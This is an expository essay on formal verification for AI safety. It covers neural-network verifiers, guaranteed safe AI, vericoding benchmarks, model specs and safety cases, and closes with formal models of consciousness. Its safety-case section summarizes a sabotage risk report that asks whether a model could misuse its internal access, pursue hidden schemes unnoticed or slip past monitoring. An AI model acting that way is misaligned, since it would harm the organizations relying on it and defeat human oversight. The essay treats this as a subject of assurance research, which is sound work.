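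The simplest method passes a lower and an upper limit through each step. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This limit is too weak to prove the property, but it doesn't refute it. The calculation does not account for the fact that a and b cannot both be 1.

A better method keeps each limit as a formula in x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and the graph of max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

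y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the property. This is **linear bound propagation**.

In a large network, the straight lines add a little slack at every neuron, so the final limit may again be too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether a chosen neuron's input is positive or negative. In each case, the neuron's behaviour is exactly a straight line. The verifier computes new limits for both cases and keeps splitting any that remain undecided, a procedure called branch and bound. With n undecided neurons, there can be 2ⁿ cases. No known method avoids such growth on every network, because hard logic puzzles can be encoded as networks, and a verifier that was always fast would solve those puzzles quickly.

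### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their neural network verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers thirteen tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, settled 1,551.

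The networks vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The drone stays stable within a given region |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | about 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to a picture leave the label unchanged |
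| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The figure of 138 million parameters makes the field look closer to current AI than it is. Large language models have billions of parameters or more. The competition also had only 18 problems about VGG16, and some allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but their designers kept them shallow so that verifiers could handle them, and the transformers label only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

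Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classifies 83.5 percent of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0 percent at a radius of 2/255. For similar networks trained for a radius of 8/255, ordinary accuracy falls below 58 percent and the share proven robust falls to about 35 percent. Even with networks trained this way, the verifier did not finish 2,994 of 60,000 properties within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

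Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. In the main track, the organizers counted 955 results from one early-stage tool as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample, along with 94 from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. The organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another produces a counterexample, they can run the network on the counterexample to check it. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false claim of proof can go unnoticed, so some problem sets contain hidden counterexamples or have known answers. In the long run, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs that another program can check, as proof assistants already do.

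Rounding is a further difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while computers round after each operation. A counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on the software and processor that run the network. The organizers fixed one software version to make their judgments repeatable, but the results may differ on another computer.

### From pictures to meanings

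Verifying local robustness around one photograph does not establish it around a new one. The network must be verified again around the new photograph, which requires knowing the correct label. A useless network can also be locally robust, since one that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly robust around every picture of a cat.

The specification becomes harder to judge when the inputs are sentences. One problem set in the competition concerns chatbots that must say they are not human when a user asks. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network uses the list to decide whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The researchers generated rewordings of known questions, including some with typing errors, and took the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The verifier tried to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere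 in the box.

A proof of this covers infinitely many points, but the points in the box don't correspond exactly to the ways of asking whether one is talking to a machine. A new wording may fall outside the box, and the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence or to a sentence with another meaning. The proof also doesn't verify the larger language model that produces the numbers. It shows that the small network meets its specification, but it remains a domain assumption that the specification captures the question.

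The drone controller depends on a different domain assumption. To keep the problem manageable, its makers trained a second small network to imitate the drone's physics, and the verifier proves stability for the controller and this network together. Any guarantee about a real drone depends on how closely the second network matches the drone's actual physics.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" framework

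Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) built a general framework around such models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with three parts. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a proof, or a weaker quantitative guarantee, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

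The framework resembles Jackson and Zave's relation K, S ⊢ R but uses different terms. The world model corresponds to the domain assumptions K. Dalrymple and colleagues' "safety specification" describes events in the world, so it corresponds to the requirement R. Their verifier has to connect the world model to the safety specification through the AI system's actual behaviour.

David Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. The plan for his programme there, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, begins with a criticism of current tests. Evaluators put a finite set of questions to an AI system and estimate how often it gives unsafe answers. Even a perfect score says little about questions outside the set, or about users who build the system into larger programs. He would prefer a guarantee of the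 form

for every plausible starting condition C: the probability of an unsafe course of events, starting from C, is at most p.

"Every" covers infinitely many starting conditions, so sampling alone cannot establish the guarantee. But the number p need not be zero.

The plan proposes a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system act only within agreed limits, and uses frontier AI in three steps:

1. AI systems help human experts to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with measurable criteria for safety and success.
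2. Developers train a controller, itself a neural network, in a way that makes its behaviour easier to verify.
3. AI systems search for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below the limit, and a verified proof checker examines the result.

As with a proof assistant, people can check the proof without trusting the AI that found it, but this check doesn't show that the model of the world is accurate. Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit the model, so the modelling language has to be one that people can read. Models from different fields also have to be compatible because, for example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity.

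ARIA divided the work into three areas: the modelling language and proof checker, the AI systems that build models and train controllers, and applications such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. The aim was one convincing demonstration in a narrow domain. The revised plan also loosened the standard of proof. It accepts strict limits on the probability of harm, but also estimates that are certain to become correct only as computation grows without limit. These estimates can be useful, but at any given time they may be wrong by an unknown amount.

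A fixed world model becomes outdated when the world changes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an AI system learn its world model as it works, while a verifier checks the model and the plans based on it. In the paper's example, a warehouse delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut. Because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there, its model predicts that the shortcut is safe. The verifier should detect that little data supports this prediction and mark the route as uncertified.

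The paper sets out a research agenda and has no experiments. Delgrange proposes having a language model revise the robot's specification when a corridor is blocked. A blocked corridor is a fact about the warehouse, so it calls for a change to the domain assumptions. But if the language model may also rewrite the rule against collisions, the robot could satisfy its specification because the specification has become weaker.

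### The dispute about the physical world

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that tests and patches will not be enough, because they expect AI systems to become better than people at finding gaps in any defence. No intelligence can do what is provably impossible, so they want powerful computers to run only programs that carry a proof of obeying specified rules. The hardware would enforce limits, such as working only in a certain place or for a certain time, and would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. AI would make this practical by finding the proofs. Tegmark also argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a medicine without them.

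Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world, much as Fetzer had argued about programs. Engineers verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain programming faults, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

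Dickson's other arguments concern the models that a proof about the world would need. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed initial measurements. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time to help, since experts have already worked on them for decades. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, takes a similar view of biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, pointing out that biologists do not know what a large share of human RNA does, so they could hardly prove that a new sequence is safe.

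Dickson adds a practical problem that would remain even with a perfect model. Buyers can check a proof about a DNA synthesizer, but they cannot easily check that their machine is the one the proof describes. The same is true of a chatbot running on a remote server. Somebody would have to keep inspecting the hardware and software, and developers may refuse to allow it.

Some of this criticism addresses broader claims than its targets need to make. Tegmark and Omohundro's example was a synthesizer that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A developer could give such a machine a list of forbidden sequences and prove that its software never starts to build one. The proof would only concern strings of letters, so it would not require simulating a human body. But it would also guarantee less, because it would not rule out dangerous sequences missing from the list and would assume that the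 machine builds what its software specifies.

Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, instead of having to verify whatever systems already exist. If nobody can predict how long a search will take, for instance, the designer can add a time limit and a safe action for when it expires. He also points out that engineers already work with layers of models, each justified by the one below. A chip designer can reason about zeros and ones because other people have studied the electronics that produce them.

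Omohundro's own example of an attack, Rowhammer, shows how this can fail. A program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to change. Omohundro sees this as a reason to model the electronics formally as well. But chip makers had assumed that reading one cell leaves its neighbours alone, and a proof based on that assumption would have been correct but useless against the attack. Designing a system for verification makes proofs possible, but it doesn't reveal which physical effects the designer has overlooked.

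The two sides disagree least about narrow, well-studied systems and most about open-ended harms. A controller for an electricity grid has a limited set of actions, and engineers have measured how grids respond. A rule such as "never mislead anyone" would require a model of every reader and every possible use of a text. Dickson's objections are strong for harms of this kind. Requiring a probability limit instead of certainty does not answer them, because someone still has to calculate the probability from a model.

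Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. One of his arguments is that even a simplified form of self-verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many useful cases can be manageable even if the worst ones are not. The puzzles that researchers encode as neural networks are equally hard in the worst case, yet the competition's best tools settled more than 90% of the problems in its main track.

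### Where to put the specification

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, has spent much of his career on proofs about whole computer systems. In his essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, he argues that verifying more of a system can leave people with less to check by eye.

Suppose a proof shows that a program does what its users want, provided that the programming language works as a document L describes. A second proof shows that the compiler makes the language work as L describes on any processor that follows a document M. A third shows that the processor's circuits follow M. Together, the proofs establish that the program does what its users want on those circuits, and neither L nor M appears in the conclusion. L may be as long as a book and may well contain mistakes, but one of the proofs will fail if a mistake matters to the conclusion.

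The proofs have to use the same L, written in the same system. Otherwise the program's proof might assume that reading the 101st item in a list of 100 returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's proof allows anything to happen in that case. The compiler could then remove a safety check, and both proofs would still be correct.

Chlipala and his colleagues have built small systems this way. One is a light bulb controlled over the internet, with a single proof covering the program, the compiler and the processor. They also verified the software of a garage-door opener, including the cryptography that lets only the owner open the door. People still have to judge the specification at the top, which describes what the door should do, and the one at the bottom, which describes the components whose behavior the proof assumes.

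Chlipala applies this to attempts to give AI systems human values. From an engineer's point of view, people are like an old and very complicated program that nobody designed to be understood. A specification that describes them would be long, and its parts would interact, so a proof involving N concerns might have to consider about N² pairs. He would rather keep people out of the top-level specification. An AI system could still build detailed models of people as internal parts, with a proof that these parts serve some simpler top-level goal.

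The argument about middle layers is convincing where there are proofs above and below them, but it does not extend to the top layer. If the simpler goal there leaves out something people care about, no other layer conflicts with the omission, and every proof can still succeed. Chlipala acknowledges that people may not be clever enough to find a suitable goal that avoids describing humans.

### Programs that AI systems write

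When an AI system writes software, its developers can avoid part of the difficulty by verifying the software instead of the AI system. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs satisfy them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose solver finds many proof steps automatically, 44 percent in Verus, a tool for Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the three.

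*VERINA* (2025), by Ye and colleagues, also tests whether language models can write the specification. It has 189 programming tasks in Lean. In the first published results, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4 percent of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0 percent, and a successful proof for 3.6 percent.

These rates were soon out of date. In 2026, the ten agents that wrote the file compressor lean-zip proved theorems about a whole working program. AI systems also write verification tools. Two researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,108 problems in the main track, with no incorrect results recorded. That is good evidence from testing, but nobody has proved the verifier correct.

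A proof of this kind gives assurance about the program even if a careless or deceitful AI system wrote it, but only about the properties in the specification. Suppose an AI system writes the bill-paying program and proves that unapproved payments never exceed 1,000 dollars a day. If the specification doesn't cover the list of payees, the program could also send that list to a stranger, and the proof would still be valid. The proof also wouldn't show how the AI system will behave on its next task. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety.

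Choosing a specification is harder still when the program controls a machine. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) reviews AI systems that write programs for robots and laboratories. In one study it cites, about a quarter of the robot's failed attempts involved a fault in the test for success, which either required something absent from the instructions or contradicted them. A robot asked to put a pot on a stove might do so and still fail the test. A formal proof that used such a test as its specification would have the same fault.

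Researchers can sometimes turn a neural network into an ordinary program. Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated procedure analyzed it and produced a short Python program that did the same, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly, not just those in the training examples. The proof doesn't cover the original network unless somebody also proves that the network and the program always agree. Tegmark calls addition a toy example, and it is easy to specify, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of a helpful answer.

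### Behaviour documents in ordinary language

Developers describe in ordinary prose how they want language models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out rules, defaults and an order of priority for conflicting instructions from OpenAI, a business using the model and an individual user. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on explaining values and reasons, with a small number of absolute prohibitions. Like a specification, both documents are optative, meaning that they describe how the model should behave. If the model departs from the document, the developer normally tries to change the model.

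But neither is precise enough for a proof. They do not formally define words such as "harmful" and "honest", so a program cannot list the cases and look for conflicts, as the tools for the A-7 aircraft's requirements did. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such problems indirectly, using language models as readers of the rules. If several careful readers follow the same rules and still reach different decisions, the rules may contradict each other or fail to cover the case.

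Researchers took more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and paired them so that serving one would mean neglecting the other. From these pairs they generated more than 300,000 requests, some neutral and some worded to favour one value, and gave them to twelve language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored how strongly each answer favoured each value and measured how far the scores differed between models. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

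The twelve models come from four companies and do not follow one document, so their disagreement could reflect different policies. Comparing OpenAI's models is more informative because the *Model Spec* is meant to apply to all of them. Where those models disagreed strongly, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to violate the document together. In such cases, the researchers found passages that allow more than one interpretation and principles that conflict, such as assuming that users have good intentions while withholding information that could cause harm. Three language models that judged whether answers complied with the document agreed only moderately, which suggests that some rules are unclear even to a reader with the text at hand.

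The draft bill-paying rules show why this can work. Five developers following them might disagree about bill 17, or about a large unapproved bill from a listed payee, and either disagreement would lead the owner to re-examine the rules.

The method can also miss faults and raise false alarms. Models trained on similar data may all resolve a contradiction the same way, which would hide it. Two models may differ even where the document is clear, because one was badly trained. Some differences are harmless, since a developer may deliberately leave room for judgment. The study is therefore a good way to find passages that deserve attention, but it is not evidence that the remaining passages are consistent or case-complete.

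### Proofs in safety cases for AI

In April 2025, more than a hundred researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides the development of trustworthy AI into the traditional steps of specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system to meet the specification and verifying that it does. It treats formal verification and quantitative guarantees as subjects for research. It recommends several layers of protection, including ways to monitor systems and intervene after release, because no single method is reliable enough.

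Developers' own arguments also emphasize empirical evidence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) is close to an assurance case. It considers whether the model might misuse its access inside an organization and concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. It argues that tests and audits found no sign of persistent harmful goals, that the model would have trouble carrying out long schemes unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch many attempts. The evidence comes from experiments and from experience with the model in use, and no central claim rests on a formal proof.

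A proof could support some branches of such a case. If a developer claims that an AI system cannot reach a certain network, a verified kernel like seL4 could help show that the software separating them blocks access, subject to the assumptions about hardware. If the developer claims that a monitor records every command, someone could specify and verify the program that passes commands along. Proving the claim that the system has no harmful goals would require a definition of good intentions, which the other two proofs don't need, and a way to tell whether a neural network satisfies it. Developers currently support that claim with tests.

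## Formal models of human consciousness and what has been machine-checked in them

A formal theory of human consciousness, like a proof about good intentions, depends on a definition, and people use the word "consciousness" for at least three things:

- **Experience.** Pain hurts, and coffee has a taste. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, "what it is like" to be someone.
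- **Access.** A person can report a piece of information, reason with it and act on it. The philosopher Ned Block named this access consciousness.
- **Self-monitoring.** A person notices their own mental states, for instance by realizing that they have stopped listening or that a memory may be wrong.

In people who are awake, all three usually occur together, so everyday speech rarely separates them, but a formal model must. The bill-paying program makes the day's total available to all its rules, and a developer could easily have it search its own records for mistakes. It would then have very simple forms of access and self-monitoring, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. A theorem about access therefore implies nothing about experience without a further assumption connecting the two, and each of the theories below contains such an assumption.

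### The Conscious Turing Machine

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum designed a mathematical model that is meant to cover both access and experience. Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, take its outline from the neuroscientist Bernard Baars, who compared the mind to a theater. A few actors perform on a lit stage, and a huge audience of unconscious specialists watches from the dark. The Conscious Turing Machine has seven components:

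- **Short Term Memory** is the stage. It holds one piece of information, called a chunk, at a time.
- **Long Term Memory** is the audience, made up of 2²⁴ processors (about 17 million).
- The **Up-Tree** runs a knockout tournament that decides which processor's chunk reaches the stage.
- The **Down-Tree** broadcasts the winning chunk to every processor.
- **Links** form between processors as the machine learns. They let it ride a bicycle, for example, without using the stage.
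- **Input** comes from sensors.
- **Output** goes to parts that act on the world, such as limbs.

Each chunk carries its sender's address, the time, a short message and a number called its value. The sign of the value indicates whether the message is good or bad news, and its size indicates how important the message is.

The tournament involves chance. Suppose four chunks enter with importance 1, 3, 2 and 2. In the first round, the chunk with 3 meets the chunk with 1 and wins with probability 3/4. If it wins, it takes their combined importance, 4, into the final. The other finalist also has 4, so each wins with probability 1/2. The chunk's overall chance is therefore 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is its share of the total importance, 8. Blum and Blum report a proof that this holds in general, so no processor gains an advantage from its position in the tree.

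They define **conscious attention**, which corresponds to access, as the moment when all the processors receive the winning chunk. To define experience, they use the machine's inner language, whose words are pointers to earlier broadcasts. A processor "unpacks" a chunk by reading the broadcasts that the words in the chunk's message point to. **Conscious awareness** arises when the machine pays conscious attention to a chunk and all the processors unpack it at once.

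Their example is a newborn machine that runs short of oxygen. A processor that monitors oxygen submits chunks with increasingly negative values until one wins and is broadcast. The design requires every processor to try to make a negative value less negative, but none has a procedure for doing so, and the limbs flail and the voice cries. Crying opens the lungs, and the value rises. A pointer to that broadcast becomes the machine's first word for pain, which later messages can include.

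So far, the model describes a computer that stores and looks up messages. Two axioms connect it to experience. Axiom 1 is that when all the processors receive a chunk at the same time, this evokes a single, unified experience in the machine. Axiom 2 is that unpacking a chunk evokes a unique subjective experience, whose strength and pleasantness depend on the chunk's value. Blum and Blum then prove that whenever the machine is consciously aware of a chunk, it has a unique, unified subjective experience. The proof takes a few lines because a machine that meets the definition of conscious awareness also meets the conditions of both axioms, and the experience follows directly from them.

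A proof assistant could easily confirm this theorem, but that would not help anyone who doubts the axioms. An ordinary program could satisfy both axioms if "evokes an experience" meant "adds a line to a log", with each broadcast adding one line that records the broadcast's value and refers to earlier lines. The formal part of the model does not rule out this reading.

In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, which presents an earlier version of the model, Blum and Blum (2021) proposed judging their definitions by how well they agree with common ideas about consciousness, how many related phenomena they explain and how well they fit the scientific evidence. The model offers explanations of dreams and of blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see. This is a reasonable way to validate a theory, but it does not prove it.

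The definitions have already changed once. In 2021, "conscious awareness" meant that all the processors receive the broadcast. The later paper calls this "conscious attention" and requires unpacking for conscious awareness, so a machine that broadcasts without unpacking no longer counts as consciously aware. Neither definition is false, but the Blums made the change because they wanted the phrase to match something outside the model.

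Their claim that conscious AI is inevitable does not follow from the theorem either. They support it by arguing that the machine is clearly possible to build and that its main features agree, at a high level, with several scientific theories of consciousness. A reader who rejects Axiom 2 could accept that someone will build the machine and still deny that it would feel pain.

### Integrated information theory

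The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues start from experience and work towards physical systems. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) presents the existence of experience as a "zeroth" axiom, followed by five more axioms, each stating a property that the theory's proponents consider true of every conceivable experience. Each axiom has a matching postulate about the experience's substrate, the physical system that underlies it.

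| | Axiom: every experience … | Postulate: its substrate … |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | exists | has parts that can be affected and can affect something |
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is specific, the way it is | picks out a specific cause and effect |
| Integration | is a whole | does so as a whole, beyond what separate parts do |
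| Exclusion | is definite | consists of a definite set of parts |
| Composition | has a structure | has subsets whose causes and effects form a structure |

*System Integrated Information* (2022) turns the postulates from existence to exclusion into a quantity, φₛ, that measures how much of a system's power to affect itself would be lost if the system were divided into parts.

If two lamps each copy the other's state once a second and both are on, both will certainly be on a second later. Cutting the wire from lamp A to lamp B and feeding B a random signal instead lowers that probability from 1 to 1/2, a loss of one bit when measured as a logarithm to base 2. If each lamp copied only its own state, no wire would connect them, and dividing the pair would lose nothing.

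The full calculation also measures how strongly the present state points to a particular earlier one, and it compares many ways of dividing the system. It uses the division that makes the least difference, because a system that can be divided without making any difference is not a whole. A set of parts is a "complex", the theory's candidate for something conscious, if its φₛ is greater than that of every other set that overlaps with it. A further quantity, capital Φ, adds up the structure inside the complex and is the theory's measure of how much consciousness there is.

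φₛ depends on physical causes and effects, so two computers running the same program can have different φₛ values. The theory can therefore conflict with the Conscious Turing Machine, in which consciousness depends on how the processing is organized, regardless of the material.

The word "axiom" also has a different meaning here than in logic, where any sentence can be adopted as an axiom to see what follows from it. Tononi and his colleagues offer their axioms as truths that anyone can confirm by reflecting on their own experience. The postulates do not follow logically from these axioms. *System Integrated Information* describes the postulates as translations of the axioms into terms of cause and effect, and those translations could be inaccurate. Also, even if every conscious thing is integrated, some integrated things might not be conscious. The theory rules this out by identifying experience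 with the structure it describes, which is a further assumption.

Researchers have recently begun to check parts of the mathematics of integrated information theory by machine. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, a preprint A. Mayeux released in October 2026, formalizes the theory in Lean, using Lean's mathematical library, and reports proofs about the postulates. Its main result is that infinitely many systems satisfy every postulate, including exclusion, and that their integrated information can be arbitrarily large. Some of the theorems began as conjectures based on calculations with PyPhi, a program that computes the theory's quantities.

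A proof can establish exclusion for an infinite family of systems, which a program cannot do by checking them one at a time. Even for a single system, checking exclusion directly requires comparing it with every set of parts that overlaps with it. Ten parts have 1,023 nonempty subsets, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Each system proved to satisfy the postulates also shows that they are consistent, at least in the form the Lean files give them.

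According to the theory, the systems in the family with very large values would be extremely conscious, even if they were simple, repetitive devices. Readers who trust the translation from axioms to postulates can take this as a surprising result about simple devices, but those who find it absurd have a reason to doubt the translation. Lean would accept the proofs whether or not the translation is correct, so they do not show that any system in the family is conscious.

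### Advaita Vedanta in Lean

Matthew Scherf, working independently, has formalized a much older account of consciousness from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy that the teacher Shankara systematized around the eighth century. Its followers hold that only consciousness, often called Brahman or the Absolute, is ultimately real. They believe that each person's true self is identical with it, and that separate people and the world around them are appearances.

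Scherf published his files on GitHub, which does not peer-review code. A later edition, written in Lean, has 69 axioms. He writes in its README that compilation "verifies that all axioms and theorem proofs are correct". Compilation does verify the theorem proofs if the files contain no unfinished ones, but it does not verify the axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, including false ones like `total_ok`.

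Vyas (2025), a reader who knew the tradition, responded to an earlier version of the project in *A formalization of Advaita Vedanta*, a post to a mailing list on the subject. He wrote that Scherf had shown Advaita's propositions to be "logically consistent and coherent". He added that this does not prove Advaita true, and that people can realize its truth only through direct experience. His distinction is correct, but showing consistency also requires an interpretation, not just a list of proved theorems.

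### A world in which nobody is awake

A small example shows how such an interpretation works and how little it may contain. The seven axioms below are simplified and do not come from Scherf's list, but they use similar terms, including waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep, the three states that Advaita teachers distinguish.

The interpretation has three objects and no world. The objects are the Absolute and two individuals, Mira and Dev, who are both in dreamless sleep.

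| Axiom | Why it is true in this interpretation |
|---|---|
| 1. Exactly one thing is the Absolute. | One of the three objects is. |
| 2. The Absolute is not an individual. | Only Mira and Dev are individuals. |
| 3. There are at least two individuals. | Mira and Dev are two. |
| 4. Every individual is in exactly one of the three states. | Both are in dreamless sleep and in no other state. |
| 5. The true self of every individual is the Absolute. | The interpretation assigns the Absolute to both. |
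| 6. Every individual who is awake perceives a world. | Nobody is awake, so nobody can violate this. |
| 7. Every world is an appearance of the Absolute. | There is no world, so none can violate this. |

All seven axioms are true in this three-object model, so they are consistent. Nobody is awake in the model, but the axioms remain true if we add a world as a fourth object, make it an appearance of the Absolute, and let Mira wake up and perceive it. The axioms therefore leave open whether anybody is awake, a question every reader can answer, so this theory of consciousness is not negation-complete.

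If all 69 of Scherf's axioms were true of the same three objects, that would prove the axioms consistent. Many axioms in a theory of this kind begin with "every" or "if", and those about waking people or worlds would hold vacuously because the three objects include neither. But a single axiom requiring somebody to be awake, or a world to exist, would rule this interpretation out, and someone would have to look for a larger one. A proof of consistency would also apply only to the edition checked, because adding one axiom can make a consistent theory inconsistent.

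*Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) uses Lean to carry out this kind of check on the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics*, which contains another famous argument that only one substance exists. The Lean files present Spinoza's axioms as a type class and give counter-models, which are interpretations in which the chosen assumptions are true and a proposition is false. A counter-model that Lean's kernel accepts shows that the proposition cannot be derived from those assumptions alone. The sleeping pair is such a counter-model to the claim that somebody is awake.

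Another limitation of Scherf's formalization is that it does not represent time. His relation "is in state" connects an individual with a state but not with a moment, so the theory can express that Mira is awake, but not that she is awake at noon and asleep at midnight. In the illustration above, axiom 4 makes it contradictory for her to be in both states. The theory could be read as describing a single moment, but it would then omit the passage from waking to dreaming to dreamless sleep, which Advaita teachers cite as evidence that one awareness persists through all three.

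It is easy to add time to the relation, so that the axiom becomes that every individual is in exactly one state at each moment. The sleepers still satisfy this axiom if they sleep through every moment, so the author would also need an axiom that every individual is awake at some time. A consistency check would not reveal that this second axiom is missing, because the theory is consistent without it, so a person has to notice that the theory allows individuals who never wake up.

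The illustrative axioms can also describe an office computer network. In this reading, "the Absolute" is the central server and "individuals" are its terminals, each of which is on, in standby or off. The "true self" of a terminal is the server that runs its programs, and a "world" is a picture on a screen. All seven axioms are true of the office if every terminal that is on shows a picture and every picture comes from the server. More axioms would exclude some readings of this kind. But however many an author adds, whether the remaining readings include human consciousness depends on what human consciousness is like, which people have to look beyond the axioms to find out.

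### The NEMS program

Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, leads a much larger independent project called NEMS, short for "No External Model Selection". It starts from the idea that if the universe has no outside, then whatever determines which of its possible futures happens must lie within it. Spivack lists 93 papers in the core series, on subjects including particle physics, time travel, institutions and consciousness, along with a collection of Lean files. He archives the papers on Zenodo, a repository that does not peer-review uploads. His stated policy is to have no unfinished proofs and, "wherever achievable", no added axioms.

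The result most relevant to AI is Spivack's argument, summarized in *Turing-Computability Excludes Phenomenal Consciousness*, that no system whose behavior an ordinary computer program could calculate meets the structural conditions for experience. Since a language model's output is a calculation with fixed parameters, it would follow that language models of any size are not conscious. The argument relies on two theorems that Lean has checked.

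One theorem builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Spivack considers a universe that contains computers and records of what they do, and he calls the process that settles its open outcomes "transputation". He argues that a program able to reproduce transputation in every case could also be used to solve Turing's problem, so no such program can exist.

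The mathematics behind this is well established, but it does not by itself show that anything in nature performs such a process. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule. No program can predict for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, even though each next step is easy to work out by hand. This unpredictability doesn't require any step that a program couldn't carry out. Spivack therefore needs a further premise, that the physical world leaves some outcomes truly open and that something inside it settles them.

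The other theorem concerns a category called SIAM. Spivack, in *What Makes Something a Genuine Agent?*, gives seven conditions for belonging to it:

1. The system accumulates a coherent record of its own past states.
2. It maintains an up-to-date distinction between itself and everything else.
3. It uses its model of itself to change itself.
4. Its model of itself is broad and current, but never complete.
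5. It chooses between open alternatives in a way that no algorithm can fully reproduce.
6. It repairs mismatches between its self-model and its actual state quickly enough to remain a unit.
7. All of this remains true if someone describes its internal states differently.

The theorem is that "feedforward" systems, which pass information from input to output by a fixed calculation, do not belong to the category. Spivack explains that they fail conditions 3 and 5, which require self-modification and choices beyond any algorithm. But this means the definition already excludes systems that work by a fixed algorithm.

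A toy version in Lean makes this easier to see. It is far simpler than Spivack's files, and it describes a machine by two yes-or-no facts:

```
structure Machine where
  changesItself : Bool
  runsAlgorithm : Bool

def Sentient (m : Machine) : Prop :=
  m.changesItself = true ∧ m.runsAlgorithm = false

theorem no_algorithm_is_sentient (m : Machine)
    (h : m.runsAlgorithm = true) : ¬ Sentient m :=
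  fun hs => absurd (h.symm.trans hs.2) (by decide)
```

The theorem that no machine running an algorithm is sentient has a complete proof in Lean, and `#print axioms` reports no axioms. Changing `false` to `true` in the definition of `Sentient` makes it possible to prove, again without axioms, that every sentient machine runs an algorithm. Lean accepts either definition, so the dispute about machine consciousness becomes a dispute about which one to use.

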